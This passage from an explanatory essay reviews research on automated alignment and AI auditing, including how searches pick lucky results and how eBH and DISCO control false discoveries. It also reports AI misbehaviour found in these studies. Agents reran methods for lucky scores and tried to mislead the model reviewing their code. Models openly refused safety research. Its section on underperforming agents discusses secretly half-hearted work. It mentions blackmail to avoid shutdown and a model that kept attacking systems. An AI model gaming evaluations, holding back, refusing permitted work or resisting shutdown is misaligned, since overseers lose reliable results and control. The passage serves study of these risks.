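Two further tests were less exposed to the search. The first was a held-out benchmark for each failure, which measured the same kind of misbehaviour in a different setting. For deception, the agents tuned their methods on three parts of the MASK benchmark, and the researchers held out DeceptionBench. The held-out data was stored under a separate user account that the agents could not read. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark.

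The researchers then used the same benchmark to choose among the leading methods. As Chen and colleagues point out, this made it a validation set. The chosen method's score on it could therefore be inflated by the winner's curse, though the bias should be much smaller than in the search itself because the researchers were choosing among only a few methods.

For the final test, the researchers used Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic. An auditor model invents a situation that might provoke the failure and holds a conversation with the model under test. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. In this study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge. The researchers did not use these scores to select anything, so the audit was a fresh test of the chosen methods. The trained models did better than the untrained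 ones for almost every failure and conversation length.

For two failures, the researchers also audited methods from other parts of the leaderboard, with 100 conversations for each method.

| Model | Petri score, deception | Petri score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Trained, bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Trained, 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Trained, about the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
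| Trained, winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The benchmark score predicted improvement well in the lower half of the leaderboard, but in the upper half, higher scores predicted little further improvement. On deception, the top-scoring method did no better than a mid-ranked one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may provide no more useful information, that small models may be unable to become much safer, or that returns may diminish. Selection by luck would produce the same pattern, because luck inflates the highest scores most. Four methods per failure are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

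### Improvements that fresh questions would confirm

One experiment shows why the agents needed several benchmarks. A team that tuned against a single prompt-injection benchmark closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so it made the model worse on the second. Three teams working on jailbreaks also each improved the score on the one benchmark they used, but the average change on benchmarks they had not seen was close to zero.

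Unlike the lucky scores in earlier cases, the gain of 70.9% is too large to be noise, and new questions from the same benchmark would probably have confirmed it. Held-out data from the same source protect against luck, but they cannot show that a method has solved only one version of the problem. Detecting that requires a test that measures the same failure in a different way.

The check for side effects had a related weakness. A method failed if the trained model was significantly worse on a test of general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a fall usually had to exceed 11 to 13 points to count as significant. None of the winning methods failed, but the score for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. If each change were equally likely to be up or down, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000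 times. The ten results are not fully independent, because they share questions and some starting models, but together they suggest a real decline that no single test could establish. The first version of the paper stated that the methods preserved general capability, and the later version states that they "largely" preserved it.

### Lucky re-runs

After the runs, an AI monitor read the agents' records for signs of cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full. The researchers flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent reran an unchanged method hoping for a better score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In the others, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to mislead the model that approved their code. A few fell into more than one category.

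Running a method twice is good practice if the researcher averages the results, but it is a problem if only the higher score counts. A leaderboard that pooled all runs of the same code would remove the incentive to rerun it for a higher score and would make the repeats useful.

Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard. It was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well, and the researchers chose no flagged method as a final result. However, the 2.4% includes only what the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation.

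### Larger models

The agents developed their methods on models with two to seven billion parameters. The researchers then used the chosen methods to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The gains on the held-out benchmark persisted, and the Petri scores were at or below those of the untrained models. This is useful evidence that the gains didn't come from lucky seeds, because each larger model needed a new training run. However, the largest model had only 14 billion parameters.

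In two other experiments, agents worked directly on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents spent a week on each model, trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. Scoring every version on dozens of benchmarks would have been slow, so the researchers used the Petri score as the target instead. The average score over the ten behaviours fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one.

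The agents could also have lowered these scores by making the model refuse more requests, so the researchers rejected any version that refused measurably more than the original. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted version had an overall score of 21.6, while a rejected one reached 48.0. Nearly all the rejected versions of this model refused too often.

A search can select for luck in a safety check as well as in a score. If many versions refuse slightly too often, those whose measured refusal rate is low by chance will pass. The winner on the 32-billion-parameter model met the limit with no margin to the three decimal places reported, and the winner on the 72-billion-parameter model passed by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. Chen and colleagues acknowledge real measurement noise in the 72-billion model's result. Auditing refusals again with new conversations would show whether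 the winners are within the limit.

### When the audit becomes the target

The most ambitious experiment used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some alignment training but lacked most of what Anthropic gives its products. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

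Petri was the optimization target here too. The researchers rejected data that made any of the ten failures significantly worse, made the model refuse harmless requests more often, or made it more likely to recognise that it was being tested. These are sensible safeguards against improving the score without improving the model, but they also determined which versions could be selected. The paper reports no further test of the selected version.

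| Experiment | Score that guided the agents | Independent test of the result |
|---|---|---|
| April, chat task | Test set, without limit | Mathematics and code tasks, and a trial of one method on a production model |
| August, ten failures separately | Three to five benchmarks | Petri audit |
| August, models of 32 and 72 billion parameters | Petri audit | None reported |
| August, early Opus 4.8 | Petri audit | None reported |

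The 65% is therefore a tuning score. Luck will somewhat inflate the best score from more than 50 attempts, whereas the released model's score was not selected that way in this experiment. Petri is harder to memorise than a list of questions, because the auditor responds to the model's output. But a search could still find data that suit the tendencies of a particular auditor and judge.

Earlier work at Anthropic gives a reason to take this seriously. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a test in which models are tempted to act unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on similar scenarios with carefully written responses cut misbehaviour on this test from 22% to about 3%, but did not reduce it on separate automated audits. Training on a much smaller dataset, in which the model advised *users* about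 ethical dilemmas, worked as well on the original test and better on an audit.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training directly on the evaluation is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it. They could tell that much of the misbehaviour remained because they had kept the audits separate. In the Opus 4.8 experiment, the audit could no longer serve as an independent test. Running the winner on the main study's held-out benchmarks, or on an audit with a different auditor and judge, would have provided one.

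### Why errors may survive review

Both studies addressed problems whose solutions could be scored numerically. In May 2026, between the two studies, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argued in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that much of alignment research has no such score. They focus on the final judgement that a new AI system is safe to use, and argue that AI agents could cause this judgement to be badly wrong even if none of them intends to deceive anyone.

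They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree about what counts as a good answer. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise because people recognise a good result when they see it. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically flawed, as in deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one.

The first part of the argument is about selection by reviewers. Suppose an agent's work contains ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. One obvious error and nine subtle ones remain, so the work has half as many errors, but nearly all are the kind reviewers miss. If developers also train agents on the reviewers' approval, the agents learn to avoid the errors reviewers notice but face no similar pressure to avoid the others. This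 resembles the winner's curse, with approval in place of a score. The work reviewers rate most highly will be partly good and partly wrong in ways they cannot see.

The second part is about counting the same evidence more than once. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). Together the papers look convincing, but they may all rely on the same theory of how such models behave.

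A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a harmless model passes every study, a scheming model passes each one with probability 1/2, and the two possibilities are equally likely beforehand. After ten independent passes, the probability of scheming is 1/1,025, or about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the studies share a flaw that lets any scheming model pass all of them. The probability of scheming after ten passes is then

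(0.1 + 0.9/1,024) / (1 + 0.1 + 0.9/1,024) ≈ 9%.

Another hundred studies with the same possible flaw would barely change the risk. Anyone who treats the ten papers as independent will therefore understate the risk by a factor of more than 90, although each paper is accurate about its own result.

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research has both problems too, but they expect the problems to be worse with AI agents, which share training data and often the same weights, make mistakes that people are not used to looking for, and produce more work than people can check. Other sciences often correct such errors through later experiments, but in alignment, people might discover them only after a company has deployed a dangerous system. Their paper is an argument and does not measure how often such errors occur or get past reviewers.

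### The August study as a partial reply

Chen and colleagues answered the argument in the first version of their study, writing that in their setting "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" determines whether a method works. The later version refers more modestly to benchmarks or evaluations that the researchers specified in advance.

This answers the first part well for the ten failures. A method that only sounded convincing to a reviewer would not have raised its leaderboard score, and the winning methods also did well on a benchmark and an audit that had not guided the agents. The result shows that agents can produce sound alignment work when there is a reliable score and the researchers keep a separate test.

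Human judgement still plays a part, because people chose the benchmarks. The single-benchmark experiments show how much depends on that choice, and Chen and colleagues write that it was hard to foresee which benchmark would lead to general improvement. The study also concerns failures that researchers already know how to measure, as its later title indicates. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about failures that researchers do not know how to measure, and about a time when agents design the measures themselves.

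The reply is weaker on correlated evidence. Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, looked for cheating, and conducted and judged the audits, so a blind spot common to these models could affect every stage. The agents' methods were also similar. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own corrected answers, and on power seeking, 95% used the same family of training techniques. The hundreds of attempts therefore explored far fewer ideas than there were attempts. The public benchmarks are somewhat independent, since many have fixed answers and came from other research groups.

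### Can agents judge research without a score?

A research programme also has to decide which projects to pursue before any results exist. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this judgement with 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. Experienced researchers discussed their disagreements before choosing the better proposal in each pair, and the benchmark includes only the choices they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

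Even a score of 60% is weak evidence of any ability. Random guessing on 92 pairs scores at least that high about 4% of the time, and the best of several guessing models would do so more often.

This contrasts with TasteVal, in which Claude Opus 5.5 chose machine-learning experiments more efficiently than human experts. There, the model received a score after each experiment and could correct a poor choice, whereas in TASTE it had only the text of the proposals. TASTE's labels are also opinions, and nobody has shown that the preferred proposals would lead to better research. On the hardest questions, the human judges may have the flaws that Bowkis and colleagues describe. TASTE is therefore a reason not to let the models it tested choose safety projects unaided, but it cannot show how good their choices would be.

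### Agents that hold back on safety work

A selector can also go wrong if the agent running the experiments does not try equally hard on all of them. Most of the errors described so far make a method look better than it is, but this one would make a good method look useless. If an agent implements an idea badly, the idea gets a low score, and a search that follows the scores will drop it. Repeating the experiment with the same agent would not help if the agent did the same poor work again. If the agent held back on only some methods, even the ranking of the methods would be wrong.

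Bowkis and colleagues do not consider deliberate sabotage, so an agent that secretly held back would add to the risks they describe. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models as coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, often openly refused to work on safety research. A refusal delays the research but leaves a visible gap in the record, whereas a half-hearted attempt would produce a negative result that looks like any other.

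## Automated searches for unwanted model behaviour

In Anthropic's August study, the researchers knew in advance which ten failures they wanted to reduce. Developers also need to find failures that nobody has listed. They can use an AI auditor, a language model that questions another model (the target) and reports how it behaves. Petri, the tool from the August study, is one example.

An auditor usually starts with a broad instruction, such as finding topics on which the target is overconfident. It proposes a behaviour, writes queries that should bring it out, sends them to the target and reads the answers. It then decides whether to ask more about the same behaviour, vary the conditions or try something else. The auditor is therefore a selector, and its reports can contain the same errors as the results of other adaptive searches.

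*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested such auditors on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess to it. The auditor questioned a model at length, then submitted ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat it succeeded in 35.5% of runs, and the most effective extra tool raised this to 58.0%.

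This scoring rewards sensitivity, so a run with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as a full success. That is reasonable for comparing tools on models with one planted behaviour, but a developer who doesn't know what unwanted behaviours a model has would have to check all ten guesses. Auditors can also waste effort on false leads. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered the targets' internal activity to make them more honest, the targets often reported faults they did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

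### One example or a pattern

A transcript shows that the target did something once, while a claim about a pattern also specifies how often the target does it and under what conditions. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat each such claim as a statistical hypothesis in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, a Google DeepMind study from November. In one example, the null hypothesis (the claim that the auditor tries to reject) is that the target's summaries of famous novels exceed 100 words at most 20% of the time.

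One long summary is almost no evidence for or against this hypothesis. If the true rate is 20%, an auditor that asks for 30 summaries should expect six long ones. The chance of getting 10 or more is 6.1%, and the chance of getting 11 or more is 2.6%, so the auditor would need at least 11 for a result that is significant at the 5% level.

The rate stated in the null hypothesis matters as much as the data. Eleven long summaries out of 30 (37%) would be no evidence against a rate of "at most 40%". An auditor that picks the rate after reading the answers can therefore make almost any result look like a discovery.

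### How many reported patterns are real

Madras and colleagues ran auditors on five tasks. The auditor had to find the dishes, topics, prompts or images for which a null hypothesis like those below was false.

| Task | Typical null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Recipes | The English recipe is shorter than the French one at most 10% of the time |
| Hedging | At most 33% of answers on a contested topic contain no hedging words |
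| Cats | At most 20% of the cats are orange when the prompt names no colour |
| Handedness | At least 10% of people in the images are left-handed |
| Symmetry | The model completes a half-drawn pattern correctly 90% of the time |

Nobody has a full list of the target's real behaviours, so the researchers checked each reported behaviour on new samples. A fresh agent, told to try both to prove and to disprove the claim, wrote 100 new queries and ran a significance test on the answers. A claim with p ≤ 0.05 counted as a true discovery.

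They estimated the false discovery rate mainly by another method, which counts the claims with p-values above 0.5. If a claim is false, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of the false claims should have p-values above 0.5, and few true claims will. Doubling the count therefore gives an estimate of how many of all the claims are false.

Both checks test whether a behaviour recurs under similar prompts. The auditor and the verifier used the same model to write queries, so verification could miss a misunderstanding common to both stages.

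The researchers tested five methods in which a language model decides what counts as a discovery without using a statistical test. They describe the false discovery rates as roughly 0.4 to 0.95, though the averages for text and image tasks vary somewhat more.

| Method | False discovery rate, text | False discovery rate, images |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the target to describe its own behaviour | 93% | 67% |
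| Spread queries evenly over fixed categories | 70% | 67% |
| Ask repeatedly in fewer categories | 63% | 59% |
| Write edge cases in response to earlier answers | 45% | 51% |
| Keep a research log, as the AuditBench agent does | 27% | 53% |

Asking the target about itself worked worst on text, unsurprisingly, because that method never observes the behaviour. In one symmetry test, a target reported that it struggled with dense patterns such as mazes and snowflakes, but it completed 99 of 100 correctly in the check. The adaptive methods had lower error rates on average, though they could also conclude too much from a small sample. For example, the log-keeping auditor reported that the same target failed on half-drawn Chinese characters more than 10% of the time, but the check found five failures in 100.

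### Half for searching, half for testing

The first remedy by Madras and colleagues works with any of these methods:

1. The auditor spends half of its queries searching and produces a list of behaviours.
2. The other half goes to new queries that test the listed behaviours, in equal shares.
3. Each test gives a p-value, which POPPER's formula, e = κp^(κ−1), converts into an e-value.
4. The eBH rule decides which behaviours to accept.

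Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced eBH as the e-value version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. To keep the false discovery rate at or below α among K behaviours, the analyst sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least

K / (αk).

The analyst then accepts the k behaviours with the largest e-values. Here are five made-up results, with α at 10% and κ = 1/2.

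| Rank k | P-value | E-value | Required: 50/k | Reaches it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00016 | 40 | 50 | No |
| 2 | 0.00028 | 30 | 25 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.00077 | 18 | 16.7 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0069 | 6 | 12.5 | No |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | No |

The largest k that passes is 3, so the rule accepts the top three behaviours, including the first, whose e-value alone would not be enough. It does not accept the fourth, although a p-value of 0.0069 would pass even a Bonferroni correction for five tests at the 5% level.

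An auditor might accept this loss because eBH keeps the average false share at or below α however the behaviours are related. Suppose the rule accepts R behaviours. Each has an e-value of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most α/K times that e-value. The false share is the sum of 1/R over the false behaviours on the list, so it is at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of all the false behaviours tested. Each of those e-values averages at most 1, and there are at most K of them, so the false share averages at most α. This holds even if the tests are dependent, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. The ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure guarantees its limit only for independent p-values or certain kinds of positive dependence, and an auditor may well test overlapping behaviours such as "long summaries of novels" and "long summaries of Russian novels".

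The guarantee also allows some choice about what to report. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that it covers any set of S behaviours whose e-values all exceed K/(αS). In the example, an auditor could report only the top two behaviours, since both e-values exceed 25, but not only the first, whose e-value would need to exceed 50. Reporting only the most alarming behaviour from an accepted list can therefore break the guarantee.

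With eBH, the average false discovery rates of the five methods fell to 2% or less on text and to between 7% and 19% on images, against a target of 10%. Some image rates exceeded the target, possibly because the auditors' wording made some claims hard to test properly. With the same number of queries, the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average, partly because of the eBH rule and partly because only half of the queries were used for the search.

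Whether this is a good trade depends on the method. On the text tasks, the log-keeping auditor reported 7.5 behaviours per run, of which 4.0 passed the check. With eBH it reported 3.2, of which 3.0 passed. eBH therefore removed one behaviour per run that passed the check and more than three that failed it.

### DISCO: letting the number of tests vary

The eBH rule requires K, the number of behaviours to be tested, in advance, but an auditor rarely knows it. If the auditor allows for 30 behaviours and tests only the five in the example, the required e-values rise from 50/k to 300/k and it accepts none of the five.

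Setting K to the number of behaviours actually tested is risky because the proof treats K as fixed. If a false behaviour looks real in early results by chance, an auditor that sees those results may use its remaining queries on that behaviour instead of testing new ones. K is then small, and the requirement low, in exactly the searches where a false behaviour has a high e-value.

Madras and colleagues' second method, DISCO, limits what the selector can see. Each round works as follows:

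1. The selector proposes a new behaviour or returns to an earlier one.
2. If the behaviour is new, an agent fixes the statistical test, the null rate and the direction of the effect. These stay the same in later rounds.
3. A separate model call, which has seen no earlier answers, writes a batch of queries.
4. The target answers them, and the test gives a p-value. The program converts it into an e-value and multiplies it into the behaviour's running e-value.
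5. The selector learns only which bin the running e-value is in. In the main experiments with three bins, the boundaries were 0.99 and 50.
6. The program freezes a behaviour when its running e-value reaches 50 or after three batches. It also abandons any behaviour that falls below 0.99.

When the queries run out, the program applies eBH to all the behaviours it tested, including those it abandoned, with K equal to the total number tested.

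With κ = 1/2, three batches with p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.01 give e-values of 5, 2.5 and 5. The running e-value goes from 5 to 12.5 to 62.5, and the behaviour freezes in the top bin. The selector receives only the labels "middle, middle, high". Behaviours with running e-values of 2 and 45 are both labelled "middle", so the selector cannot favour the one at 45.

Once the bins are known, the exact e-value of a false behaviour carries no further information about how many others the selector tested. The researchers can then simulate false behaviours and calculate the possible error. With only two bins, below and above the ceiling, the false discovery rate is at most

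αA + MP,

where A is the highest average e-value of false behaviours that have stayed below the ceiling, M is the largest possible number of behaviours, and P is the chance that a false one reaches the ceiling. With α at 5%, M = 30, a ceiling of 200 and κ = 1/2, A is about 1 and P is 0.00006, so the limit is 5.2%. With a ceiling of 50 and κ = 0.2, it is about 12%, and the final eBH cut has to be stricter to compensate.

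The experiments used a version of this calculation that accounts for what happened in the run. Its 10% limit holds if no false behaviour reached the ceiling, and the probability that none did was about 97% on average. Allowing for the other 3% raises the overall limit to about 13%.

The proof makes two assumptions besides the freezing and the bins. First, the distribution of p-values for a false behaviour must be known. The researchers ensure this by adding a little randomness to the p-values. Second, earlier queries must not influence the target's answers, which is true of a fixed model in separate conversations but not of an assistant with a memory. Like any test, DISCO also needs queries that represent the stated conditions and a judge that labels the answers correctly. It does not cover an auditor that rewords a behaviour after seeing results and keeps the old evidence.

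### What DISCO gained

The closest comparison is a batch-by-batch search that sets K in advance to the largest number of behaviours the budget allows. A third search accepts any behaviour whose e-value reaches 10, without correcting for how many behaviours it tested.

| Task | True discoveries, K fixed in advance | True discoveries, DISCO | True discoveries, no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 3.69 | 5.58 | 6.48 |
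| Hedging | 6.50 | 11.69 | 12.00 |
| Cats | 3.14 | 6.50 | 5.33 |
| Handedness | 8.19 | 13.20 | 11.62 |
| Symmetry | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.80 |

Compared with the fixed K, DISCO raised the average number of true discoveries per run from 4.39 to 7.11 on text and from 4.11 to 6.92 on images. DISCO gained almost nothing on the symmetry task. Madras and colleagues suggest that models have poor intuitions about that task, but the budget also allowed only eight batches, which left little room for K to vary.

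The search without a correction did about as well as DISCO, and its estimated false discovery rate was also only about 1%. Most of the behaviours that reached its threshold were real, so a correction had little to remove. But an auditor does not know beforehand whether real behaviours are rare, and in a simulation where they were, the same search exceeded its target false discovery rate while DISCO did not.

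DISCO's estimated rate was 1% or less, far below the permitted 10%, so it probably discarded some real behaviours unnecessarily. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) describes this as a common weakness of eBH. Madras and colleagues already used a stronger form of the rule, which first raises each e-value by a factor calculated from the known distribution.

Hiding the results from the selector did not appear to harm the search. On text, DISCO with three bins made 8.94 true discoveries per run, compared with 5.28 for an unrestricted version whose selector could see exact e-values and summaries of the answers. On images, the two versions made 7.04 and 6.80 true discoveries per run. The unrestricted version's guarantee becomes much weaker if any unfinished behaviour has a large e-value, which may explain some of the gap.

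### When one example is enough

None of the five tasks involved a dangerous behaviour. A researcher checking whether a model will give instructions for a chemical weapon, or whether an agent will sabotage its user's work, may object that a pattern is the wrong thing to look for. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write that for high-stakes risks "even a single failure can be catastrophic". Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that if a model receives a million queries a day, a harmful answer with a one-in-a-million chance per query will occur about once a day.

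DISCO would nearly always miss such a behaviour. Even if the behaviour occurred once in 1,000 queries, three batches of 30 queries would have only a 9% chance of containing at least one instance. The full 900 queries of the recipe task would have a 59% chance, and reaching 95% would take about 3,000 queries, all devoted to that one behaviour.

For a dangerous behaviour, the appropriate null hypothesis is that the target never does it. One genuine instance refutes that, however many thousands of prompts the auditor tried first. This holds even though an adaptive search can exaggerate how often the behaviour happens. If the null hypothesis were instead "at most 1% of the time", it would be true of a behaviour with a rate of one in 1,000, and more queries would not help to refute it.

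The instance has to be genuine. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave its single most likely answer. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, an automated judge found at least one harmful answer for 74% of the requests. Testing a single answer can therefore miss a lot, but drawing so many answers also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. A person or a second judge should therefore read the flagged answers.

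An instance of unwanted behaviour can also be real but depend on a contrived situation. Anthropic urges caution about the frequencies in one of its own collections of failures, because the search aimed for interesting failures and often used details tailored to the models under test. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), researchers gave Petri auditors different background material and found that the scores can be sensitive to it, so rates measured this way can depend on the auditor as well as the target model.

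*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses a more restrained auditor. The auditor continues a realistic session as the same user and is told not to push the target or try again if the target behaves normally. This should give a fairer idea of ordinary behaviour, but it will find fewer rare failures.

Rerunning a serious incident with one detail changed can be more informative than counting similar cases. After Claude models took misaligned actions in cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic edited one transcript to include stronger signs that the systems were real, then reran it. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking them, which weakens the explanation that it had simply mistaken a real system for a simulated one.

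Researchers can also estimate how often a rare failure happens without waiting for it to occur. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely in the altered model, it counts as one thousandth of an answer. The method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Jones and colleagues instead measure how likely each test query is to produce the failure and extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

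### Choosing between missed failures and false alarms

A search should favour sensitivity when missing a failure would do far more harm than a wasted check, and when someone will check each lead before acting on it. If a check takes 100 queries and missing a real failure would do as much harm as wasting 10,000 queries, a lead is worth checking whenever it has more than a 1% chance of being real. By that standard, even leads from the worst method in the DeepMind comparison, which made 93% false claims on text, would be worth checking.

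Reliability matters more when people will act on the list directly, for example by publishing a claim of bias, ranking models or retraining the target. Retraining against a failure that does not exist can itself do harm, as when Anthropic's agents produced models that refused too many requests. Reliability also matters when an auditor produces more reports than people can read, because real failures are then easy to overlook.

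A developer can use both standards in one audit, testing ordinary patterns with eBH or DISCO and sending any apparent instance of a behaviour on a prewritten list of dangerous ones to a reviewer, whatever its e-value. The report should then describe behaviours that failed the statistical cut as unconfirmed, not absent, because the procedure can miss real patterns. For example, if the target writes long summaries 30% of the time and the null rate is 20%, DISCO with batches of 30 and κ = 1/2 would abandon the pattern after the first batch more than a quarter of the time.
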